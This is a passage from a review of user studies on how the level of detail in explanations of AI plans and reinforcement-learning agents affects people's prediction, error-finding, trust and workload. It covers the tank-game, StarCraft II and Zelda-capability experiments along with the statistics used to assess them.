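# User Studies of Plan Explanation Detail: Predicting Planners, Finding Their Errors and Correcting Them

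## Plans, explanations and levels of detail

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. Given a description of the current situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Robots are also planners in a loose sense, as are software agents that learned their behavior by trial and error, because both act over many steps. People who work beside such a system often have to decide whether to let it go ahead. The system can explain its plan to them in a sentence or in several pages. Researchers have tested how the amount of detail affects people's ability to predict what the system will do next, notice that a plan is bad and fix it, and how much effort this takes.

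### What a planner works with

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning problem as a list of five things, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the pharmacy". A is the set of actions. I holds the facts that are true at the start, G the facts that must be true at the end, and C gives every action a cost. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add) and the facts it makes false (del). If s is the set of facts true now, and all the preconditions of action a are in s, then taking a leads to

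s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false from the state, then adds the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if running it from the start I ends with everything in the goal G true. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost. The facts and actions make up the domain model, which stays the same from job to job while the start and the goal change.

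*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a mapping from every possible state to an action. If a plan relies on a lift and the lift breaks down, the plan fails, but a policy already has an action for that state. However, a policy has no list of steps to read out as an explanation.

None of these definitions checks the model against the world. A plan can be optimal in the model and foolish in the building.

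### One plan told three ways

An invented hospital robot has to bring linen to Ward 5, on the fifth floor, and a chilled medicine to Ward 3, on the third, and then return to its charging dock. The dock, the laundry and the pharmacy are on the ground floor. The robot has a lower bay, an open tray and a refrigerated drawer. The nurse on Ward 3 has asked for the medicine to come first.

Told in one sentence, the plan is this: the robot will take linen to Ward 5, then medicine to Ward 3, and come back.

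Told in four steps:

1. Load the linen and the medicine.
2. Deliver the linen to Ward 5.
3. Deliver the medicine to Ward 3.
4. Return to the dock.

Told in twelve low-level actions with reasons:

1. Drive to the laundry, because the linen is there.
2. Load the linen into the lower bay, because it fits nowhere else.
3. Drive to the pharmacy, because the medicine is there.
4. Put the medicine on the open tray, because that takes the least arm movement.
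5. Drive to the lift, because both wards are upstairs.
6. Ride to the fifth floor, because Ward 5 is there.
7. Hand over the linen at the desk by the lift, because this completes the linen order.
8. Ride to the third floor, because Ward 3 is there.
9. Hand over the medicine at the desk by the lift, because this completes the medicine order.
10. Ride to the ground floor, because the dock is there.
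11. Drive to the dock, because no orders remain.
12. Connect to the charger, because the next job needs a full battery.

The plan contains two mistakes. One is that the medicine travels on the open tray instead of in the refrigerated drawer. Only action 4 of the longest version shows this, so a user who reads just the four steps cannot find it. The reason given for action 4 is also useful because it shows that the planner took arm movement into account but ignored temperature, so it will make the same mistake with the next medicine.

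The other mistake is the order of the deliveries. The single sentence clearly puts linen before medicine. The long version contains the same information in actions 7 and 9, but each of those actions has a sensible reason, so a reader who checks the lines one at a time will find nothing wrong with either. This made-up case shows that detail could make some mistakes easier to find and others harder, but experiments are needed to test whether it does so with real people.

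Both mistakes come from the problem description rather than the search. G contains "the medicine is at Ward 3" but neither "the medicine is cold" nor "the medicine arrives before the linen".

### Reasons, alternatives and outcomes

An explanation can contain more than steps. Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why this plan?" or "Why not that one?" that must let the person check that the plan has some property, such as reaching the goal or being optimal.

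Reasons often take the form of causal links. Riding to the fifth floor makes "the robot is on the fifth floor" true. This must be true before the robot can hand over the linen, which achieves part of the goal. A chain of such links connects every useful action to the goal.

Rejected alternatives help answer "why not" questions. The usual method, which *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes, turns the person's question into a constraint, solves the problem again under that constraint, and compares the two plans. Suppose the nurse asks why the robot does not bring the medicine first. In the new plan, the robot stops at the third floor on the way up, then continues to the fifth. It travels ten floors in all under either plan, so the original order has no advantage and the robot can bring the medicine first without travelling farther. According to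 *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people tend to ask "why" about one part of a plan and "how" or "what" about the whole. A single fixed level of detail is unlikely to suit both kinds of question.

An explanation can also state expected outcomes: when the medicine will arrive, how much battery will be left, how likely a delay is.

How much of this a person needs depends on why they are puzzled. Chakraborti and colleagues give two causes. The person may be unable to search through as many possibilities as the planner can, and then an abstraction, a shorter description that drops or groups details, may help. Or the person's mental model, their understanding of how the system works, may differ from the model the planner uses. The most useful explanation is then the difference between the two models, which can be very short. The nurse would learn more from "The planner takes no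 account of temperature" than from a list of all twelve actions. To produce that explanation, however, the system would need a model of what the nurse takes for granted.

### What "more detail" mixes up

Going from the four-step version to the twelve-action version changed several things at once, and each of them can vary without the others.

An explanation can include more steps of a plan without describing each step in more detail. In the experiment reported in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants saw a picture of the scene and a written list of the robot's actions, which grew by one action at a time. After each addition, they picked the robot's goal from three candidates or said they did not know. The plans averaged 9.14 actions.

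Fineness is how much activity one step covers. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) stores what a robot has done as a tree, with raw sensor readings and joint positions at the bottom and summaries of events and goals higher up. Any level of the tree can be used to describe the same ten minutes of activity.

The amount of justification also varies separately. Removing every "because" clause from the list above would leave the same twelve actions in roughly half the words. The number of explanation types rises when a designer adds a map, a confidence figure or a rejected route. Length on the page is another separate measure, since a wordy one-sentence summary may be longer than four terse steps.

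Real systems tend to vary these together. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a robot that narrates its work in three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a summary of several sentences without numbers or part names, and Debug mode adds both. If people did better with Debug than with Info, it would be unclear whether the extra facts, the finer grain or the numbers had helped. An earlier scheme, from *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016), lets a mobile robot separately adjust the abstraction, specificity and locality of its route description, where locality means which part of the route it covers.

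The timing of detail matters too. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, which studied explanations of training data rather than plans, compared showing people all the detail at once with letting them open it gradually. People who opened it gradually took in much more than those who read summaries, and reported a similar mental load. Showing the same detail all at once did not reliably beat a summary.

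### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can also be detailed and wrong. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic to distinguish truth from coverage. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). The robot's four steps are sound but very incomplete. If the robot said it used the open tray for safety, when the program had only counted arm movement, that would make the explanation less sound without making it shorter.

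Kulesza and colleagues tested this with a music recommender and 17 people, none of whom had a computer science background. The program picked songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a chain of simple tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanation showed a sample of those trees, a less sound one showed a single tree that approximated the vote, and the least sound showed a tree with one test. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 15, 10 or 5 similar listeners and included or left out a confidence figure and a flow chart of the whole process. They scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting wrong statements about the program from right ones.

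The researchers had expected the medium version to work best, but most of its readers scored near the bottom. Three of the four best scores came from people who had the soundest and most complete version, though even the best score was only 8.4. Sound but incomplete explanations left people with some of the worst mental models. Complete but unsound explanations produced the second-highest average score, but also the three lowest trust scores.

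This evidence is only suggestive, because each version had four or five readers, the study was qualitative, and a music recommender does not plan. Completeness also rose partly through extra types of explanation, some of which readers hardly used. Only two people mentioned the confidence figure, once each.

Planning researchers also use "complete" in a narrower sense, for an explanation that states everything needed to establish a particular claim about a plan. The start, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the twelve actions are enough to establish that the robot's plan reaches its goal. They are not enough to establish that no lower-cost plan exists, because that claim is also about every plan the planner rejected.

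### What the experiments measure

In a forward prediction test, people say what the agent will do next before they see it, as in experiments where they guess an agent's next move in a strategy game. In a judgment task, they say whether a plan is valid, or good, or better than another. In an error-finding task, they also say where the fault is. A nurse who has a bad feeling about the robot's plan has judged it, but hasn't found the error until they point to action 4. In a correction task, people also repair the plan, here by moving the medicine to the refrigerated drawer. A person can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, the four-step version lets the nurse predict that the robot will visit Ward 3 after Ward 5, but doesn't help them find the tray.

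Trust is harder to define. Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as willingness to put oneself in a position of vulnerability, but most questionnaires measure something milder. Kulesza and colleagues computed their trust score by adding people's answers to two questions, whether the explanations were accurate and whether they left out anything important, so it measured trust in the explanations more than in the recommender. Overreliance is the behavior of accepting the system's output when it is wrong. A high trust rating alone cannot reveal it, since the system may deserve the rating, so researchers have to include faulty plans and count how many people accept them. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that people can be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear. This is one reason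 for the dispute over how much researchers can learn from self-report, meaning people's ratings of their own understanding or trust.

Workload, the mental effort a task demands, is usually measured by self-report as well. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which its developer describes in Hart (2006), *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*. People rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. For each of the 15 possible pairs, they also choose the item that matters more to their idea of workload. An item's weight is the number of times they choose it. Suppose a participant rates the six, in that order, at 80, 10, 40, 60, 20 and 30 out of 100, with weights 5, 0, 3, 4, 1 and 2. The weighted score is 840/15 = 56. Many researchers use the unweighted average instead, which here is 40. Both scores are called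 NASA-TLX. Kulesza and colleagues used only three of the six ratings.

Hart found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted scores, and they disagreed about which was more sensitive. The review also found no agreed score at which workload becomes too high, and noted that workload and performance don't always change together. For example, a dull monitoring job may look easy and still wear people out. A more recent and more critical review, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), reports no agreed definition of mental workload. Its own experiment found little evidence that the index detects the differences that matter to designers of computer interfaces. So when a study reports that a longer explanation caused no extra workload, the questionnaire may have missed an increase.

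### Designs, p-values and effect sizes

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version of an explanation, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions, and the researchers compare that person's results across them. Within-subjects designs usually have more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference, because they remove much of the variation between people. However, seeing one version can affect how people respond to the next, since a nurse who has caught the tray error once will look for it again. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if a specified statistical model were true, typically one in which the versions do not differ. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, stress that it does not measure the probability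 that a hypothesis is true, or the size or importance of an effect. A large p-value in a small study is poor evidence that two explanations work equally well.

The size of an effect needs a separate measure. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. The conventional benchmarks are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls them arbitrary. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.5 means that a random person from the better group outscores a random person from the other about 64% of the time. Partial eta squared, another common measure, is the share of variation in scores associated with the condition after setting aside other factors in the design. Its value depends heavily on that design. In an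 example from Lakens, averages of 7.7 and 8.7 give a partial eta squared of 0.26 if the scores come from separate groups and 0.71 if they come from the same people measured twice.

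## Predicting an agent's next move in strategy games

Games suit forward prediction because a researcher can pause before any move, then resume play to check people's predictions. At Oregon State University, 124 students without training in AI made 14 such predictions each, some with explanations of the agent's earlier moves and some without. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues briefly reported the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Their later paper, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds workload ratings and an analysis of how the students made their predictions.

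### The tank game

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters. At each decision point it must attack a fort, tank, town or city in one of the quarters, and the target may belong to an enemy or a friend. The agent gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying a target, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The task ends when the tank dies. The 14 decision points covered four tasks.

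The researchers built this game because commercial strategy games have too many options. StarCraft II, for example, offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions, and viewers easily miss the important ones. In the researchers' game, a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

Each student had a 20-minute tutorial. Then, at every decision point, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. The screen then showed the agent's actual move, with an explanation if their group received one. They had 12 minutes for the first decision point and 8 for each of the others. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked and filled in the NASA-TLX.

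The study was between-subjects, with four groups of about 31 people. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both.

### How reward bars work

The agent learned through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that followed. For each action a in situation s, it estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward from taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. Someone who sees only these estimates can tell which action the agent ranks highest and by how much, but not why.

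Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a), summed over the reward types c.

The tank agent had six types, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). A separate small neural network estimated each part. In the following invented example, the three parts not shown are zero.

| Expected future points from | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
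|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | 60 | 30 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 80 | 100 |
| Damaging friendly forts | −30 | −40 |
| Total, Q(s,a) | 110 | 90 |

The agent attacks the big fort, which leads by 20 points. The fort scores 30 more points for damage and loses 10 fewer through harm to friends, but scores 20 fewer for destruction. The students' screens showed these rewards as bars, one for each of six reward types at each of four possible targets, or 24 in total.

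During training, the agent corrected each part after every action, using a rule called SARSA:

Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α (R_c(s,a) + γ Q_c(s′,a′)).

R_c is the immediate reward of type c, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The discount γ was 0.9 and the learning rate α was 0.1. Suppose the current estimate for damaging enemy forts is 60, the attack brings 21 points of damage, and the estimate for the next action is 50. The target is then 21 + 0.9 × 50 = 66, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 60.6.

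This rule learns from whatever the agent does next, including its mistakes. During training, the agent took some actions at random to discover new ones, and it sometimes hit a friend. The penalties for those accidents stayed in its estimates after the random actions stopped.

### How the researchers made the saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect an output. To make one, the program changed one object on the game map, recalculated Q_c(s,a), and recorded the absolute change in value as the object's score. For example, if Q_c(s,a) falls from 80 to 5 when the program relabels an enemy fort as friendly, the fort scores 75. The program then divided each score by the largest score for the same reward type and kind of change in 16,855 games. If that maximum was 150, the fort gets a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

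The program made five kinds of change, each with its own map. It removed a tank, swapped friend and enemy, swapped big and small, turned a city into a fort or the reverse, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30% and kept the larger effect. The tutorial for students compared the maps to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is a loose way to describe sensitivity to a change.

The researchers aimed for explanations that were both sound and complete, in the terms Kulesza and colleagues used for the music recommender. They avoided simplifying either explanation and showed all the agent's inputs and outputs on the screen.

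### Better descriptions, more effort

The researchers scored the final descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted a few for misconceptions. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (F = 8.37, p = 0.005, where F is the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them). The published variance table implies a gap of about 23 points and a Cohen's d of about 0.74, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

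Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over no explanation. This does not show that people need both, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can come from groups that hardly differ. Students who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, outscored the rest (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). The evidence for the bars is therefore stronger, though the maps may also have helped.

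The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 students who wrote that the agent maximizes its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The point students noticed least was a flaw in the agent's estimates. Because of accidents in training, they contained heavy penalties for hitting friends, even when the agent was attacking enemies. The trained agent did not seem to attack a friend unless it had no other option, so these penalties were badly miscalibrated. The researchers call this "paranoia". Only eight students described it, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight being in the two groups that saw them would have been about 0.3%. But the other 54 students who saw the bars did not mention the flaw, although the researchers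 had asked about misbehavior at every decision point.

Students who saw the bars also reported more mental demand than students who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), with a Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. This comparison leaves out the group without explanations, so it doesn't measure how much more demanding the bars were than no explanation. At every decision point, the group with both explanations took longer than the researchers expected from adding up the extra time that each explanation added on its own. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

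### Predictions did not improve in step

At decision points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with no explanations made the best. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At points 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least three quarters of the students without explanations were right. At points 10 and 12, no group did better than random guessing, and at point 10 nobody in the reward-bar group was right. No group improved over the 14 decisions.

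Reward bars did seem to help students predict one odd behavior of the agent. None of its six reward types covers tanks, and it ignored an enemy tank unless that was the only enemy on the map. Many students expected it to attack the tank, either because the tank was weak or because it was threatening an ally. At point 4, 77% of students guessed wrong, and about two thirds of those who guessed right had seen reward bars. At all three points with an enemy tank, the two groups with bars were the most accurate.

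Points 6, 9 and 11 are weak evidence that explanations harm prediction. The researchers singled them out after seeing the results and give no significance test for them. If the four groups finished in a random order at each point, independently of the other points, this pairing of best and worst would appear at three or more of the 14 points about one time in ten. The students' comments make the harm more believable. One student in the combined group wrote that it was "confusing all around" to find the main factor from the maps and bars.

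### Why describing and predicting came apart

The scoring partly explains this. A student could earn 75 points by writing that the agent is consistent, maximizes its score and attacks enemies. These statements are true but don't help predict which of two enemy forts the agent will attack. Its preference for large, healthy targets does help, but it is only a tendency. At point 6 the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and one student without explanations predicted this because that enemy's health was lowest. A student with both explanations reasoned that the agent looks at its own health, then at who is a friend, and that it attacks enemies with more health. That student chose the wrong quarter of the map, though the rule about healthier enemies would have earned credit in the final description.

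The groups also based their predictions on different information. Students without explanations cited the current map as a reason for 11.6 of their 14 predictions on average, while those with reward bars cited it for 9.1. The reward-bar group often tried to guess the next bars and work out the move from them. They did this 3.5 times on average, compared with once for students who saw only saliency maps. This is hard, because the student has to estimate what six neural networks will calculate for several targets. A rough rule about the objects on the map can work better, at least when the choice is simple.

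Predicting an agent's move also requires more detail than describing the agent, because a prediction often depends on how much one reward counts relative to another, which a general description can leave out. In the invented example above, someone could correctly explain that the agent balances damage against the risk to friends and still choose the wrong fort, because the totals are only 20 points apart.

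### Kind, amount and timing

The four groups differed in both the kind and the amount of explanation they saw. No group saw fewer or coarser reward bars, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detail from the effect of having the bars at all. The combined group also saw more than the explanations of the two single-explanation groups put together, because it had four rows of saliency maps and the saliency group had one. Its trouble at point 6 could have come from the number of maps, from having to combine two kinds of information, or from looking back and forth across a crowded screen.

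The groups were also somewhat unbalanced, because the researchers assigned each session of up to six people to a single condition. Engineering students made up 39% of the group without explanations and 66% of the group with both. This probably explains little, since studying engineering was almost unrelated to description scores overall (r = 0.08).

Students predicted each move before they saw its explanation, so the experiment tests whether explanations of past moves help them predict moves on a new map. An explanation of a plan can instead cover actions still to come, as when a nurse reads a hospital robot's plan before it sets off.

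Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a next-action test rules out any explanation that states the next action, even where users would need to know it. They add that the next action may be easy to guess, and that it reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. For longer tasks, they suggest asking people about the agent's goal or its next subgoal. They still prefer tests like these to ratings alone.

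### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Participants did predict better in an online experiment of almost the same size, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019). It used a cut-down version of StarCraft II in which the agent had four actions, including building supply depots, building barracks and attacking. The researchers drew a graph by hand of how nine variables affect one another and assigned an action to each arrow. For instance, more barracks allow more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy units and buildings. The program then learned the strength of each arrow from recorded play.

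The program answers "Why did you do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards at the end of the chain. A full answer would name every variable along the way. The researchers feared this would overwhelm people, so they kept only the first and last links. They call this shorter answer "minimally complete".

To answer "Why not something else?", the program works out the conditions under which the other action would be the best choice and reports how they differ from the current ones. In the researchers' example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, and barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings later.

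The researchers split the 120 participants, who were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, evenly into four groups. One group saw only video of the game. Another received "relevant variable" explanations, which state that an action is likely to increase some quantity. The other two received causal explanations, one in an abstract version and the other in a detailed version whose graph also included the agent's smallest individual actions.

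Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. Each answer came as text with the relevant part of the graph, and participants rated the answers after each clip. They then watched eight new clips without explanations and chose the agent's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". A causal chain from the first part explained the behavior in four of these clips, while the other four required participants to combine chains. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong answer earned none.

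Participants averaged 10.90 points out of 16 with abstract causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 with no explanation. Those given abstract explanations scored significantly higher than those given none (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034). The average without explanations was close to the 8 points someone would get by answering "I don't know" every time, but people rarely chose that option, and the averages hardly changed when the researchers gave it no points. By that scoring, the abstract group got about 68% of the predictions right and the group without explanations about 53%, a difference of a little more than one prediction in eight. Guessing among the three descriptions would give 33%.

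Comparing the abstract and detailed versions is the closest either experiment comes to testing detail by itself. The abstract group scored 0.73 points higher, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.735). The confidence interval runs from 1.1 points in favor of the detailed version to 2.6 points in favor of the abstract one. With 30 people per group, the sample is too small to tell whether adding the small actions lowered scores substantially, raised them slightly or made no difference.

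The ratings only partly matched the predictions. People found the abstract causal explanations more complete, more sufficient and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but did not report understanding significantly more. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft player.

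### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Anderson and colleagues | Madumal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory, about two hours | Online, about 40 minutes |
| When explanations appeared | After every move | When participants asked |
| Predictions | 14, each before the explanation of that move | 8, after all the explanations |
| Possible answers | Any object on the map | Three descriptions or "I don't know" |
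| Clearest gain | Written descriptions | Predictions |

The StarCraft test matched its explanations more closely than the tank game test did. The researchers made sure that a causal chain from the first part applied to half of the clips. Events in StarCraft also follow a natural order, since an agent needs barracks before it can train soldiers and soldiers before it can attack, so someone who has learned the causal chain knows much of what tends to come next. The choice between two forts in the tank game has no such order and depends on sums that may be nearly equal.

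The explanations also differed greatly in how much they showed on the screen. One group of readers saw a sentence and a fragment of a graph when they asked a question, while the other saw up to 24 bars and several rows of maps without asking. Either difference could explain the results, and nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation using the same game and the same test.

### Follow-ups from 2020 to 2026

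*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) partially replicated the earlier result for causal explanations, using 90 Mechanical Turk workers and three custom scenarios in StarCraft II. In the scenario closest to the original game, people predicted 53% of the moves correctly with causal explanations and 38% without. This 15-point gap matches the earlier one, although a test on each person's average fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The gaps were 9 points in a rescue mission and 4 points in a building task that the participant shared with the agent, and neither was significant.

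The same experiment tested a longer explanation, which adds the later action that the current action makes possible. For example, the agent trains soldiers because this will allow it to attack. Participants predicted better with these explanations than with none in all three scenarios, by 60% to 38%, 80% to 62% and 81% to 46%. The advantage over the ordinary causal version was significant only in the shared building task. Here a little more content improved prediction, but it named an upcoming action, which is very close to what participants had to predict.

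Reward bars have also helped people answer questions about what the bars show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) had people judge which of two rewards an agent valued more, in Pacman and in a highway driving game. The bars improved their answers in both games, and adding a summary of important moments from the agent's play gave no further improvement. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used the same kind of question and let people look back at the explanations while answering. Because the bars show the agent's preferences more or less directly, these tests are closer to the Oregon State description task than to its prediction task.

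Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had 29 university students predict an agent's next action in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, read an explanation, and then predict again. To produce the explanation, a program fitted a decision tree to the agent's behavior, took the chain of tests that led to the current action, and had a language model put it into plain English. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times higher with this explanation than without one. If half the students had been right at first, that would mean 80% were right afterwards.

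Having longer to think is unlikely to explain the whole gain on the second guess, because other explanations in the same experiment did much worse. One of them presented the same decision path as a plain list of rules, and the odds of a correct answer were 18 times higher with the language model's version. Since both versions came from the same path, the wording of the explanation and its inferences about the agent's intentions seem to have mattered a great deal. The students could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts.

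Richer explanations also improved prediction when several agents worked together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a baseline that covered each agent separately with new explanations that included how the agents' tasks depended on one another and which events were uncertain. People answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations, even though these were more complex. For some questions, the explanation covered which tasks could come next, so it again overlapped heavily with the test.

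In *CausalXRL*, the newest of these studies, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that the earlier causal graphs convey little in games with many units, because a relationship such as "attackers destroy the enemy base" always holds and is obvious to anyone watching. Their graphs connect the numbers of different units and buildings, and show how strongly each number affects the others in the current situation. They tested the graphs on eight experienced strategy-game players using MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research. Each player answered prediction questions with and without the graphs. All eight answers were correct with the graphs, and four of eight were correct without them.

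The direction is encouraging, but an exact paired test on those numbers gives p = 0.125, and the researchers present the study as exploratory. The players without the graph also had other help. They could look back at earlier moments of the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered, while players with the graph could not look back at all. One expert was puzzled by a graph in which two kinds of unit each reduced the number of the other, and saw it as a trade-off in what to build only after the experimenter explained it.

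## Describing behavior through low-level actions or higher-level abilities

When Madumal and colleagues added the agent's smallest actions to their explanations of StarCraft II, people's predictions did not clearly change, but the abstract and detailed explanations still shared most of their terms. A bigger change is to replace the small actions altogether, so that people read "defeat the monster" instead of "press S, then A, then E". *Learning User-Interpretable Descriptions of Black-Box AI System Capabilities* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) tested this with a small video game, and people did better with the higher-level terms. This may not mean they understood the agent better, because the new terms also shortened the answers they had to choose from.

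### How a program finds an agent's capabilities

The game resembles *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, moves around a grid that contains walls, a key, a door and a monster called Ganon. To win, Link must defeat Ganon and get the key, in either order, and then leave through the door. The agent controls Link with five keyboard keys. W, A, S and D turn or move him, while E picks up the key or defeats Ganon. Pressing W moves Link up only if he already faces up and the cell above is free. If he faces another way, W only turns him to face up.

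Verma and colleagues call something the agent can do at a higher level, such as defeating Ganon, a "capability". Their program finds capabilities without inspecting the agent's internals, but someone must first give it a list of facts that the user understands, such as "Link is next to Ganon" or "Ganon is alive". The program observes the agent playing and translates each state of the game into these facts. Many states translate to the same facts. For example, the list has no term for the direction Link faces, so the facts stay the same when he turns around. Whenever the facts change, the program records a possible capability.

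The conference presentation of this work, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022), gives an example in which Link is standing next to Ganon and the agent presses S, A, E and A. The first two keystrokes leave Link in the same cell and change none of the user's facts. E kills Ganon, so "Ganon is alive" becomes false, and the program treats S, A and E together as one capability. The final A moves Link into the cell where Ganon stood, which is another capability.

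The program then determines the preconditions and effects of each capability. For each fact, the options are that it must be true, must be false or does not matter. To choose between two options, the program gives the agent a simulated task whose outcome depends on which option is correct. For instance, to test whether Ganon can be alive at the start, it places Link beside a living Ganon and checks whether the agent can reach the same situation with Ganon gone. The agent can, so the program rejects the option that Ganon must be dead at the start.

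Verma and colleagues prove that the agent can carry out each capability from every state that meets its preconditions. They assume that the game is fully visible and free of chance, that the user's facts can express the capability, and that the agent can move between any two states that look the same in the user's terms. Under these assumptions, the descriptions are sound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, although they leave out the keystrokes and the route.

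### Choosing a sequence of keystrokes or capabilities

The researchers recruited 108 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly split them into two equal groups. Everyone read the rules of the game. One group then read what each keyboard key does, and the other read about six capabilities: going next to Ganon, the key or the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door.

The capability descriptions had no names, so participants read each list of conditions and effects and picked the phrase that best summarized it from eight options. Everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91% were right. For picking up the key, 84% were right, and the rest thought the capability was breaking the key. People could therefore translate the program's output into ordinary language fairly reliably.

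After quality checks, the researchers analyzed the answers of 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. Each of five questions showed a starting and an ending picture of the game and asked which sequence would take Link from one to the other. Both groups saw the same pictures and chose from five options, which were strings of keys for the keystroke group and sequences of capabilities for the capability group. One of the strings was 13 keystrokes long.

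The capability group got more answers right and took less time. The difference in time was significant on all five questions (p < 0.05), but Verma and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy. They conclude that capabilities made it easier to analyze and predict the agent's behavior.

Shorter options could produce both results even if people understood both kinds of description equally well. Reading several long strings of keys takes time, and each key is another chance to make a mistake. If people followed each step correctly 95% of the time, whether a keystroke or a capability, they would follow 13 keystrokes without a mistake about 51% of the time, but three capabilities about 86% of the time.

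The rules may also have helped the capability group more. Everyone read in the rules that Link needs the key and must defeat Ganon, so a person could choose "go next to the key, pick up the key" without learning anything from the descriptions. No group answered the capability questions after reading only the rules, so the experiment did not measure how much the descriptions added.

The questions also tested what the agent could do more than what it would choose to do. An agent that always fights Ganon first and one that always fetches the key first can carry out the same sequences, so a person could answer all five questions correctly without knowing which of the two they were dealing with.

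Checking a plan faster is still useful, for example to someone who has to approve plans written in capabilities. But the user's list of facts limits what such a plan can reveal. Verma and colleagues mention a self-driving car that drives too close to the curb. A description in the user's terms can reveal this only if those terms include something like distance from the curb.

### Grouping what a robot explains

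Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) described a robot's reasons in higher-level terms in *Are We On The Same Page?*. In their experiment, an earthquake has damaged an office building, and a robot guides a trapped person to the exit. The person knows the building as it was before the earthquake, so the robot's route may look strange. The robot explains what has changed until its plan makes sense to the person.

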